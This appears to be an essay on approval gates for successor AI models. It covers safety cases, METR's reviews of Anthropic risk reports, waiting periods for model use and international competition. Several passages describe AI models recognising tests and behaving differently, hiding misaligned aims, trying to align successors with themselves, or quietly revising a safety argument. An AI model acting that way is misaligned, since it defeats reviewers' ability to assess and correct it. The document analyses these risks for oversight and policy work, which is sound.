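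Chemicals are easier to review than successors in two respects. Toxicologists can often compare a new chemical with related ones whose effects they know, and a chemical does not behave differently because it is in a laboratory. The chemicals case is good evidence that changing the default can slow approvals and add conditions without ending approvals, but these differences make it weaker evidence that reviewers of successors could find the grounds they need.

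### Whether a demand for positive grounds is a ban

Critics of affirmative verification usually object that no superhuman successor could satisfy it. Nobody can formally define safety for one, tests are less informative once a model recognises them, and reviewers cannot follow the engineering. If no successor can pass, the rule is a ban, and its supporters should say so.

This would follow if reviewers had to find a successor safe for every purpose, but they can approve it for one use at a time. Suppose a company wants a successor to write mathematical proofs on a computer with no network connection, and a simple program checks each proof. Reviewers need evidence that the checking program works, that the theorems are stated correctly and that the computer is isolated. They do not need to know what the successor would do with access to a bank account. If it did well for a year, they would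 have grounds for allowing similar work, but little evidence about how it would behave with more freedom.

The complaint is much stronger when the successor would be used to build the next one. A company gains a great deal from that work, people can check little of it, and a fault may pass to every later model. Requiring affirmative verification might well amount to a ban until there are better methods of review, but that alone doesn't make the requirement wrong. If the possible loss is thousands of times the gain, reviewers in the example above should hold back every successor in the middle row until they learn more about it.

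Companies can reply that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. Bostrom illustrates this reasoning with a technology that brings a small benefit to its inventors and a larger harm to everyone. If the harm will happen whatever they do, even fairly altruistic inventors may decide to take the benefit. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival would release an equally dangerous successor. By refusing to release its own, the company then prevents only a tenth of the expected loss. If it counts only its own gain, its break-even loss rises from 113 to about 1,130 times that gain.

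The public's break-even point stays the same, because the rival's successor would bring the same benefits and dangers. A company under competitive pressure thus has a reason, which the public does not share, to reject affirmative verification. This supports applying the rule to all developers at once, which would be hard to arrange, but it doesn't show that the rule is mistaken.

A strict rule may also fail because reviewers relax it. While a valuable successor waits, they will be under pressure to approve it, and the easiest grounds to find will be the absence of warning signs. In the example above, that absence lowers the chance that a successor is unsafe only from 1% to 0.7%, and would lower it even less if dangerous successors usually recognised the tests. If reviewers accept it as positive proof of safety, they are applying a red-flag veto, even if the policy requires more. They can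 make this less likely by writing down, before they see any results, what evidence they would accept and how often they would expect a successor with a serious fault to produce it.

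## Sign-off as a way to force an explicit safety argument

When reviewers write down what evidence they would accept, the builder has to explain in writing why the successor is safe before they will sign. Some people think this is the main benefit of an approval gate, and that it hardly matters whether the reviewer can judge the explanation. Having to write it may improve safety regardless of who signs.

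Requiring a written safety argument before sign-off could help in three ways. People who write an argument down often discover that part is missing. Outsiders who know more than the reviewer can criticize it. And if something later goes wrong, anyone can look up what the company had predicted. A company may get one of these benefits without the others. Its staff may learn a lot from writing a confidential argument that no outsider can criticize. If the company pays a consultant to write one for publication, outsiders can criticize the argument, but the staff may learn nothing.

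### The parts of a safety case

A safety case makes a claim about one system in one use and divides the claim into sub-claims that would together make it true. Evidence supports each sub-claim, but only if certain assumptions hold.

Suppose a company wants a successor to write and run experiments for the next model. The company claims that over six months and a million tasks, the successor will not get any harmful change into the next model's training code. The safety case has three sub-claims.

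| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The successor cannot change the code unless a person approves the change | Access settings and a log of all changes | There is no other way into the code |
| The people who approve changes would catch a harmful one | They caught 188 of 200 faults that colleagues had planted | The successor's faults would be no harder to spot |
| The successor almost never attempts a harmful change | It made no attempt in 5,000 test tasks | It behaves the same way in tests and in real work |

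Someone who knows nothing about machine learning can partly test the sub-claim about access by picking 20 changes from the log and telephoning the people who supposedly approved them. If four of them have never heard of the change, the log's record of approvals is unreliable. Engineers can partly test the sub-claim about catching faults by planting subtler ones, but only ones that people can think of. No one can yet test the assumption that the successor behaves the same way in tests and in real work, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and reviewers have to decide before the real work starts.

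Writing the case out also lets people do the arithmetic. With no attempts in 5,000 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over a million tasks, that would mean 600 attempts. The people approving changes missed 6% of the planted faults, so about 36 harmful changes could get through even if the untestable assumption holds. The company claimed there would be none. Each piece of evidence looks good by itself, so the author might never have noticed the gap without combining them.

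Real safety cases are much longer. In the misalignment section of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic makes eight main claims, several with sub-claims, and lists the argument's limitations. One of the claims is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four grounds for it, but none supports such a strong conclusion alone. It says two of them show that such misalignment is "unlikely" and the other two show that it is "somewhat unlikely".

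Several moderately strong reasons can together make a strong case if they don't share a weakness. If each of the four grounds independently cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of five, together they would cut them by a factor of 5⁴ = 625. If the same weakness could defeat all four, the combined factor might be little more than five. A model that hid its aims well would weaken at least two of the grounds, because it could pass the alignment assessment and earlier models could have hidden their aims in the same way. An outsider can point out a shared weakness like this without knowing how to train a model, but only if the company has written down its reasons.

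### What METR found in Anthropic's arguments

Anthropic practised making an explicit safety argument for its 2025 models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Two colleagues wrote an internal review, and Anthropic shared drafts with METR, which published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on the same day as the report.

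METR has since reviewed several of these documents, and its reviews are the best available test of what outsiders can do with a written safety argument. In March 2026, it reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment (METR, 2026). By August, Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its own argument. METR's objection may have contributed to this, although evaluation awareness was becoming hard to ignore anyway.

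In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument drew on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that favoured the company's conclusion.

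A more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The omission later mattered because in November Anthropic cited its overall rate of progress as part of the reason it had met its threshold for automated research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but evidence from after the model's release suggested that the model could not do research by itself in key fields.

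The October review reached a similar verdict on a more serious question, Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the claim was right. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

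A "low" rating from such methods is weak evidence. METR's agreement may also not apply to the next model. Successors are usually more capable, which will weaken METR's main reason for agreeing, and the doubts about Anthropic's methods will remain until the company improves them.

The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing the company's comments. But an outside critic who needs the company's permission to publish protects the public less than one who doesn't.

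### Two versions of the same argument

The public version of the August report left out examples that had led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read all of it would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

The public and private versions of the section on automated research differed in a similar way. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

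Both public versions sounded more reassuring than the private ones, and outsiders who criticize a public version are criticizing a different argument from the one Anthropic relies on. The company may have had good reasons for the secrecy.

A written report can also reveal things that make a company look bad, which a company that wanted only a signature would have little reason to mention. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights several alarming disclosures that he thinks Anthropic did not have to make. One was that agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Another was that Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

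According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by a cybersecurity blogger, Anthropic also used the August report to disclose an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous use, and to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Writing the earlier report had not been enough to find the gap, but because the old assessment was on record, readers could see that it had changed.

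A rating of catastrophic risk is much harder to check against events than a narrower prediction. Suppose one analyst puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 10%, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. After a year without a catastrophe, the observer should put the chance that the first analyst is right at only about 52%. But if a safety case predicts that staff will catch 94% of harmful changes, the company can plant another 200 faults and count how many the staff catch.

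### The record in other industries

British offshore oil and gas operators have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, a requirement introduced after explosions and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. The best-known failure of a safety case came later, in military aviation.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot-air pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier.

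In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined how the Nimrod's safety case was produced. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read the manufacturer's reports. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

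Companies that build successors could easily make the same mistake by relying on the good record of earlier models. The Nimrod that burned had in-flight refuelling equipment that the original aircraft lacked and that added to the danger, so the 30-year record was partly that of a different machine.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and understandable to the people who used the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming the aircraft was safe.

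In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it is not. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Anthropic counted the missing survey answer as a "no", which is the kind of mistake she would expect, although a single mistake is only weak evidence for her argument.

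Leveson's main counterexample is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which requires verifiable facts about how each vessel was designed and built. From 1915 to 1963, the navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE and has not lost a certified submarine since. The programme relies on evidence such as inspected welds and tested valves, but nobody knows which measurements would provide comparable evidence about a successor's aims.

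Her criticism mainly threatens the benefit to the writers, who may not look hard for gaps in an argument they want to win. It matters less for outsiders, who have no reason to want the argument to succeed. A company could also assign some of its own experts to write the opposing case, with the same access and time.

No study has clearly shown that safety cases reduce accidents. In a 2017 report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed practitioners. Much of the support they found came from experience and expert opinion rather than comparisons of accident rates. Such comparisons are hard to make because industries tend to adopt safety cases after a disaster, when they are changing many other things too. The inquiry into Piper Alpha made 106 recommendations, so a fall in accidents afterwards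 would not show what safety cases had contributed.

### The dispute over using safety cases to set the pace

Some people want governments to require something like a safety case from every leading AI company. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that outside assessors with the same access as an employee estimate the risk from each company's work over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to stay below a limit.

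The group illustrates the limit with numbers it calls highly uncertain. It supposes that developing AI at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the scheme could reduce this to about 40%. Three leading companies could then each run a risk of roughly 1% a month, for a combined risk over 18 months of 1 − 0.97¹⁸, or about 42%. The group admits that this is an enormous risk to permit. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition only a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour.

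The case for the scheme is that it limits risk, which is what people care about. A limit on computing power slows safe and dangerous research alike, while a limit on risk rewards companies for reducing the danger. A company could stay under the risk limit by choosing a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model caught trying to align its successor with itself. Companies would also need plans for events such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected.

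Even so, the group ranks this last among four options because it needs the most preparation and is easy to do badly. The scheme depends on competent assessors, but their judgment is hard to check. Companies would press them for lower estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A poor version might also displace rules that are harder to game.

In November, Westover (2026) argued on the same group's blog, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, that the world would get a poor version. He considers a rule under which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the auditors would have to fall back on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to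 let work continue. Companies would carry on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

Westover has another objection, which would apply even if auditors knew exactly which deployments would cause direct harm. A thief could steal a company's methods before the company deployed anything. A company that waits until danger is close may also be unable to stop in time. And companies would have a reason not to look for problems, as they would under a red-flag veto.

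AI Futures Project does not think its risk limit is ready for use, and Westover wants to develop a science of risk assessment, so their positions are closer than they look. They differ mainly over how much a safety argument should permit in the meantime. Westover prefers cruder limits for now, such as a ban on using recent models for AI research.

Twice in 2026, METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion. Anthropic would have been stopped both times if auditors had to stop any company with an unconvincing safety argument, but not if they had to stop only companies whose risk they believed to be too high. Companies and governments in a hurry would probably favour the second rule. The auditors' best guess would then decide the outcome, and a company could pass with a bad safety argument.

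This supports Westover's fear that approval would not depend on the quality of the argument. But the documents still have some use, because METR found specific faults in them that it could not have found if Anthropic had published only a rating. Governments could therefore require companies to publish safety cases now, while relying on simpler limits to control the pace of AI development. A company would have less reason to hide weaknesses in its safety case if a good one did not let it develop AI faster.

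### When an AI writes the argument

Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. In the future, a company might have AI systems write the whole safety case, perhaps for a successor that those systems helped build.

The benefit to the writers would shrink most. An AI system might notice sooner than a person would that the example above allows for 36 harmful changes. But if it quietly revised the claim in the final draft, the people who signed would never learn how weak the original argument had been. They could avoid this by asking the AI to list the problems it found and what it did about each one.

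Outsiders could still look for faults in the text, and AI systems could help them. AI Futures Project points out that people can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory after an audit. Such an auditor could read the confidential version without carrying secrets to a competitor, which might reduce the gap between the public argument and the confidential one. Outsiders would still have to decide whether to trust its verdict, because they could not check any faults it found in the confidential pages.

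If an AI writes the safety case, reviewers also lose the writing itself as a clue to weak reasoning. When people write a safety case, muddled writing often reveals muddled thinking, and an evasive paragraph may show where they had doubts. A capable AI could write an equally clear and confident case for a safe successor and an unsafe one. Having the AI redraft the text until reviewers stop objecting makes this worse, for the same reason that repeated submissions do.

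Comparing predictions with later events loses the least value when an AI makes the predictions, because other people can check a prediction no matter who made it. People should choose what the AI predicts, since it could otherwise stick to predictions that are vague or certain to come true. They could ask how many planted faults staff will catch in the next six months, or how often the successor will try to open files without permission. They should also count the results themselves, or at least check a sample of the records.

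A company can test whether the people who sign have understood the safety argument by asking them to name, without AI help, the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false. In the example above, a good answer is the assumption that the successor behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. Someone who had only skimmed a report as long as Anthropic's (186 pages) might not be able to give that answer.

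## How far an approval gate slows the succession of models

Delay is the only effect of an approval gate that doesn't require reviewers to understand what they are approving. If reviewers held every successor for two weeks and then approved it without reading any of the safety argument, the company would still start using each one two weeks later than it would without the gate.

An approval review delays a new model by the review's full length only if the company could have used all of that time. If engineers need ten days to prepare the computers for the model anyway, a 14-day review that runs alongside that work delays the model by four days.

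### The arithmetic of a fixed delay

Suppose AI speeds up research so much that each generation of models takes half as long to build as the one before. The first takes 180 days, the next takes 90, and the sixth takes less than six. All six together take about 354 days. If each model must also pass a 14-day gate before anyone may use it to build the next, the six gates add 84 days. Six 60-day gates add 360 days, which slightly more than doubles the total.

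| Generation | Days to build | 14-day gate as a share of the cycle | 60-day gate as a share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 7% | 25% |
| 2 | 90 | 13% | 40% |
| 3 | 45 | 24% | 57% |
| 4 | 22.5 | 38% | 73% |
| 5 | 11.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 6 | 5.6 | 71% | 91% |

A 14-day gate hardly affects the first generation but takes up 71% of the time needed for the sixth. Without it, the company could finish that generation in under six days instead of almost 20. The company would therefore be most tempted to drop the gate when it slows development the most.

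Without a gate, the building times would total at most 360 days, however many generations followed. A 14-day gate would limit a company to 26 generations a year, even if building a model took no time.

In practice, training a large model can take weeks or months of computing, and faster research doesn't easily shorten that. The example also assumes that all research stops while a model waits for approval, but a real company would continue its research with the previous model.

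### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants the law to impose a delay of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He wrote that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities and spent it on alignment.

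His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), made the idea more specific. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. If the agency did nothing, the company could go ahead when the time ran out, so the proposal is a red-flag veto with a minimum delay.

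Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter summary of the essay, notes that safety and security staff may still use the model during that time. According to Parekh, Amodei calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

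Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

### How much time the waits would buy

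The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made the simplest estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. Häggström found the promise hopelessly inadequate even under assumptions that favoured Amodei, including that research would stand still during each wait. He also thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate.

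Forecasters who assume that research continues during the waits estimate shorter delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress. He estimated that a 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and the estimates for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

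Gould and Bostock (2026) looked further ahead, to superintelligence, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, and concluded that Amodei's proposals would not provide an extra year or two. Their model came from the same group as the one Lifland used, so the similar results are not independent confirmation.

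The delays are shorter than Häggström's because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If the new model would make research twice as fast, the old one does seven days' worth of its work in 14 days, and the wait costs only seven days. If the new model is 20% faster, the wait costs little more than two. In general, for a wait of W days,

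time lost = W × (1 − old speed / new speed)

When models improve in many small steps and every step has to wait, the losses add up to roughly

total delay ≈ W × ln(final speed / initial speed)

Each doubling of research speed then adds a delay of about 0.69 times the wait, or just under ten days if the wait is 14 days. By this rule, a delay of two weeks corresponds to about one and a half doublings, four weeks to about three, and 37 days to almost four. The published figures for the 14-day wait therefore probably differ mainly because the forecasters chose different milestones, some much further into the acceleration than others.

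The rule overestimates the delay from long waits, because long waits also slow the acceleration that makes waiting matter. Consistent with this, Gould and Bostock's longer wait is more than four times as long as their shorter one but causes only 3.4 times the delay.

None of these numbers is very reliable to the day. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a measured gain will have real value. Changing that one assumption moved the automation of white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a far bigger shift than any of the proposed waits would cause.

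Total delay may also be the wrong measure of what Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock quote him describing the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Under a 14-day wait, only models that already existed at the start of a fortnight could do capabilities research during it, so no model could build a better one that then built a better one still in the same fortnight. The rule would prevent the most extreme kind of runaway, though a single model might still make more progress in that time than people could follow.

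An approval gate would slow the succession of models only if it covered small improvements too. A company could make ten improvements of 5% each, none of them significant alone, and end up with a model 63% better. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, closes this loophole by comparing each version with the last model that completed its waiting period, so a new version would also have to wait once the total improvement became substantial.

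### Delaying a model without delaying the danger

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so when training starts, the company can use better methods than it had in November, and the model may be more capable than it would otherwise have been.

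Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He is measuring how much ground Anthropic loses in the race, while Lifland is measuring how much longer the world has before AI becomes dangerous, so a delay can set a company back substantially and still give the public very little extra time.

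The delay may still be useful. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its model weights harder to steal, the next model will be better protected from theft, even if it is as capable in January as it would have been without the delay.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an announced delay changes what a company would have done anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training, as it might have done without the announcement. If so, the announcement would have changed little. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. External evaluators working inside the company could also check.

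### Rules that need no approver

If delay is the aim, a government could impose it without an approval gate. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to do or assist with AI research. This works like a waiting period three times as long as the longest initial wait Amodei suggests.

Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Researchers need computers to run experiments and AI agents, so a tight limit would slow them every day, even if they went back to an older model. But better algorithms get more out of the same computers, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. If efficiency tripled in a year, an unchanged limit would allow three times as much effective research by the end of that year.

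These limits on computing power don't require officials to judge whether a particular model is safe, so they would work even if reviewers understood nothing about the models. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block a particular model, because he considers that better than trusting companies to weigh the risks for the public. A government could use both measures.

### What people add to a timer

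A timer runs out at the same moment whether the successor is safe or dangerous, so its expiry is no evidence of safety. People can do better than a timer if they can extend the wait and learn something about the successor during it.

Occasional extensions add little to the average wait. If an agency extended one wait in ten by 60 days, the average would grow by six days. The power to extend is valuable only if the agency can tell which models are dangerous. If it can't, it might as well set a longer wait for all of them.

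More time helps reviewers find faults that are slow to appear. As models become more capable, annawang expects more problems that testers cannot bring out quickly, such as those that arise when many agents work together or when a model works on one task for a long time. Suppose testers who have not yet found a fault always have a 50% chance of finding it in the next 30 days. Their chance of finding it would be 28% in 14 days, 75% in 60 days and 88% in 90 days. But if the successor recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them, 90 days of testing may reveal no more than 14.

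Anthropic exempts safety and security work from the wait, so the people doing it get the new model two weeks before capabilities researchers do. Estimates of total delay leave out this benefit, which is greater when more people do such work. Constantin reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

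The exemption is hard to apply to some work. Using the new model to find tasks on which an AI can cheat during training is safety work, but it could also make future models more capable. At present, a company employee decides whether such work may go ahead during the wait.

Human reviewers may also cause more delay than a fixed waiting period would. If six models finish training in the same week, their 14-day waiting periods can overlap, but a single team that reviews one model at a time and needs 14 days for each would take 84 days. Careful review could therefore become the slowest part of development. That would be good for anyone who wants a slower pace, but it would give the company a strong reason to hurry the reviewers or replace them with AI.

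Waiting to use a new model can be more dangerous than using it early. Annawang imagines a developer finishing a model that could stop another one already causing damage. Unlike a timer alone, an outside auditor could allow staff to use the new model early for that incident only, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

### The objection from competition

A company that waits alone may fall behind. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay a company by 126 days, or about four months. If its rivals did not wait, that could erase a lead of a few months. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and leave much of the lead intact. This may be why Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait and is asking Congress to impose the 60-day wait on everyone. Reuters' *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026) likewise presents the difference between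 the two waits as a sign of pressure from investors and the AI race.

Häggström thinks this is no excuse. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic's position in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The calculation changes if stopping might persuade others to slow down. If a joint slowdown had a 95% chance of going well, Anthropic should stop whenever its chance of bringing one about was greater than

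(0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 57%

The weakness of the argument is that every company can believe it is the careful one, and then none of them stops. It is also an argument against stopping altogether, and it gives much less reason to refuse a wait of a few weeks, because a company can wait that long and still be among the leaders.

Amodei hopes that voluntary steps will spread. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but points out that Anthropic also pulls its rivals towards superintelligence by racing there itself. If other companies copied the 14-day wait but worked harder to keep up with Anthropic, development could speed up overall.

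A law that applied to all American companies would mostly answer the objection that a company waiting for approval would fall behind its domestic competitors, since they would have to wait too.

### The objection from China

American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a 60-day wait delayed every American company by about four months and Chinese developers lost no time, a lead of two to eight months would remain. This rough estimate suggests that the United States could adopt the waits that Amodei proposes and stay ahead. It would lose its lead if it slowed down by the year or two he hoped for in September, unless it also slowed China.

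According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that there are other ways to restrain China and that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports tighter controls on exports to China but rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many more years than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. His disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. The American lead might nearly cover one more year of alignment research, but if the work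 takes ten, the United States could not delay long enough on its own without losing its lead.

An international agreement would need verification. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with companies open about everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work. A waiting period is difficult to verify because an auditor can record when a model was finished, but would also need access to the company's systems to know that nobody had used it for research. A limit on computing power would probably be easier to check because large computing centres are harder to hide.

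Each side would also have to believe the other's reasons for slowing down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) interprets Anthropic's June report on recursive self-improvement as a call to slow or pause development, and draws attention to its timing. Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering only days before. A Chinese reader might therefore suspect a commercial motive, although the timing doesn't make the warning insincere.

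### Pressure to shorten the wait

Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement. That is only one morning's price, and it may only mean that investors expected a 14-day wait to cost the company very little. They could react differently to a wait that took up most of each development cycle, as the 14-day gate does by the sixth generation in the example above.

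A company can end a voluntary experiment whenever it likes. A legal minimum would be harder to remove, especially if the agency could lengthen a wait but could shorten one only for a specific emergency. The company could still save time by declaring a model finished early and improving it during the wait. Under annawang's version, the company gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model when the wait begins. Any change to the weights produces a different fingerprint, so the company would have to either use the model it submitted or restart the wait with the improved one.

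## Whether people can legitimately ratify what they do not understand

A government can make a company wait without understanding its models. Letting the company go ahead afterwards is harder to justify, because the risk then falls on people who had no part in the decision. Approval by the right people might make the decision a rightful one. A sceptic can argue that nobody is able to give it:

1. A decision that puts everyone at grave risk needs authorisation by those people or their representatives.
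2. Authorisation counts only if whoever gives it understands what they are authorising.
3. Nobody understands a superhuman successor.
4. Therefore no approval of a superhuman successor is legitimate.

An approval process could still catch or delay a faulty model, even if people have no reason to accept its approval as rightful. The argument also doesn't justify a company in proceeding without asking, because if nobody can validly say yes, the company has no permission. Refusal is easier to justify, since people can refuse a successor they don't understand without imposing a new risk on anyone, though they may lose its benefits.

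### Who may put everyone at risk

People impose small risks on one another without asking permission, as drivers do on pedestrians. But elected representatives wrote the traffic laws, and one driver can hurt only a limited number of people. If a successor had a one in 10,000 chance of killing everybody, the expected number of deaths would be about 800,000.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) gives a more general reason to accept the first premise. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. He thinks such power always needs justifying, because it threatens people's freedom, their standing as equals and their ability to run their own affairs together. Besides producing good results, whoever holds the power must use it within rules that others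 can enforce and must have the right to hold it.

Lazar's strictest standards apply to power used to govern, which means settling and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. A company that trains a model is not obviously governing anyone. It may be more like the owner of a factory that could explode, though we normally expect such factories to have a licence. But a successor that did much of an economy's work, and refused to do some of it, would settle many norms. The first premise is therefore plausible whether the company is governing or only running something dangerous.

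Someone who thinks only results matter will still reject it. A company might say its successor will cure diseases, and that the patients won't care who approved it. Lazar accepts that a valuable enough goal could justify bypassing the people affected, but only if there is no less objectionable way to get a comparable result. Asking them first is less objectionable, so the company would have to show that asking would prevent the cures. Companies come close to this argument when they say that a less careful rival would build the successor first.

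The company can't rely on its customers' agreement to its terms, because customers can't accept a risk on behalf of their neighbours. It can't get everyone's consent either, because one refusal among eight billion people would be enough to block it. The first premise therefore depends heavily on the words "or their representatives". A patient may risk her own life, but a majority that accepts a risk to everyone also risks the lives of children and of people who voted against it.

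### What a patient or a legislator has to know

The second premise looks much too strong as stated. Most patients could not describe their own operation, but few people think this makes their consent worthless.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court set out what doctors in England and Scotland must tell patients before they consent to treatment. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Her doctor did not tell her that in a vaginal birth there was a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck. This happened, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of any reasonable alternatives, which in her case included a caesarean. It did not require doctors to teach patients obstetrics. Detailed knowledge of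 the anatomy would not have put a patient in a better position to consent if she had never heard about the risk.

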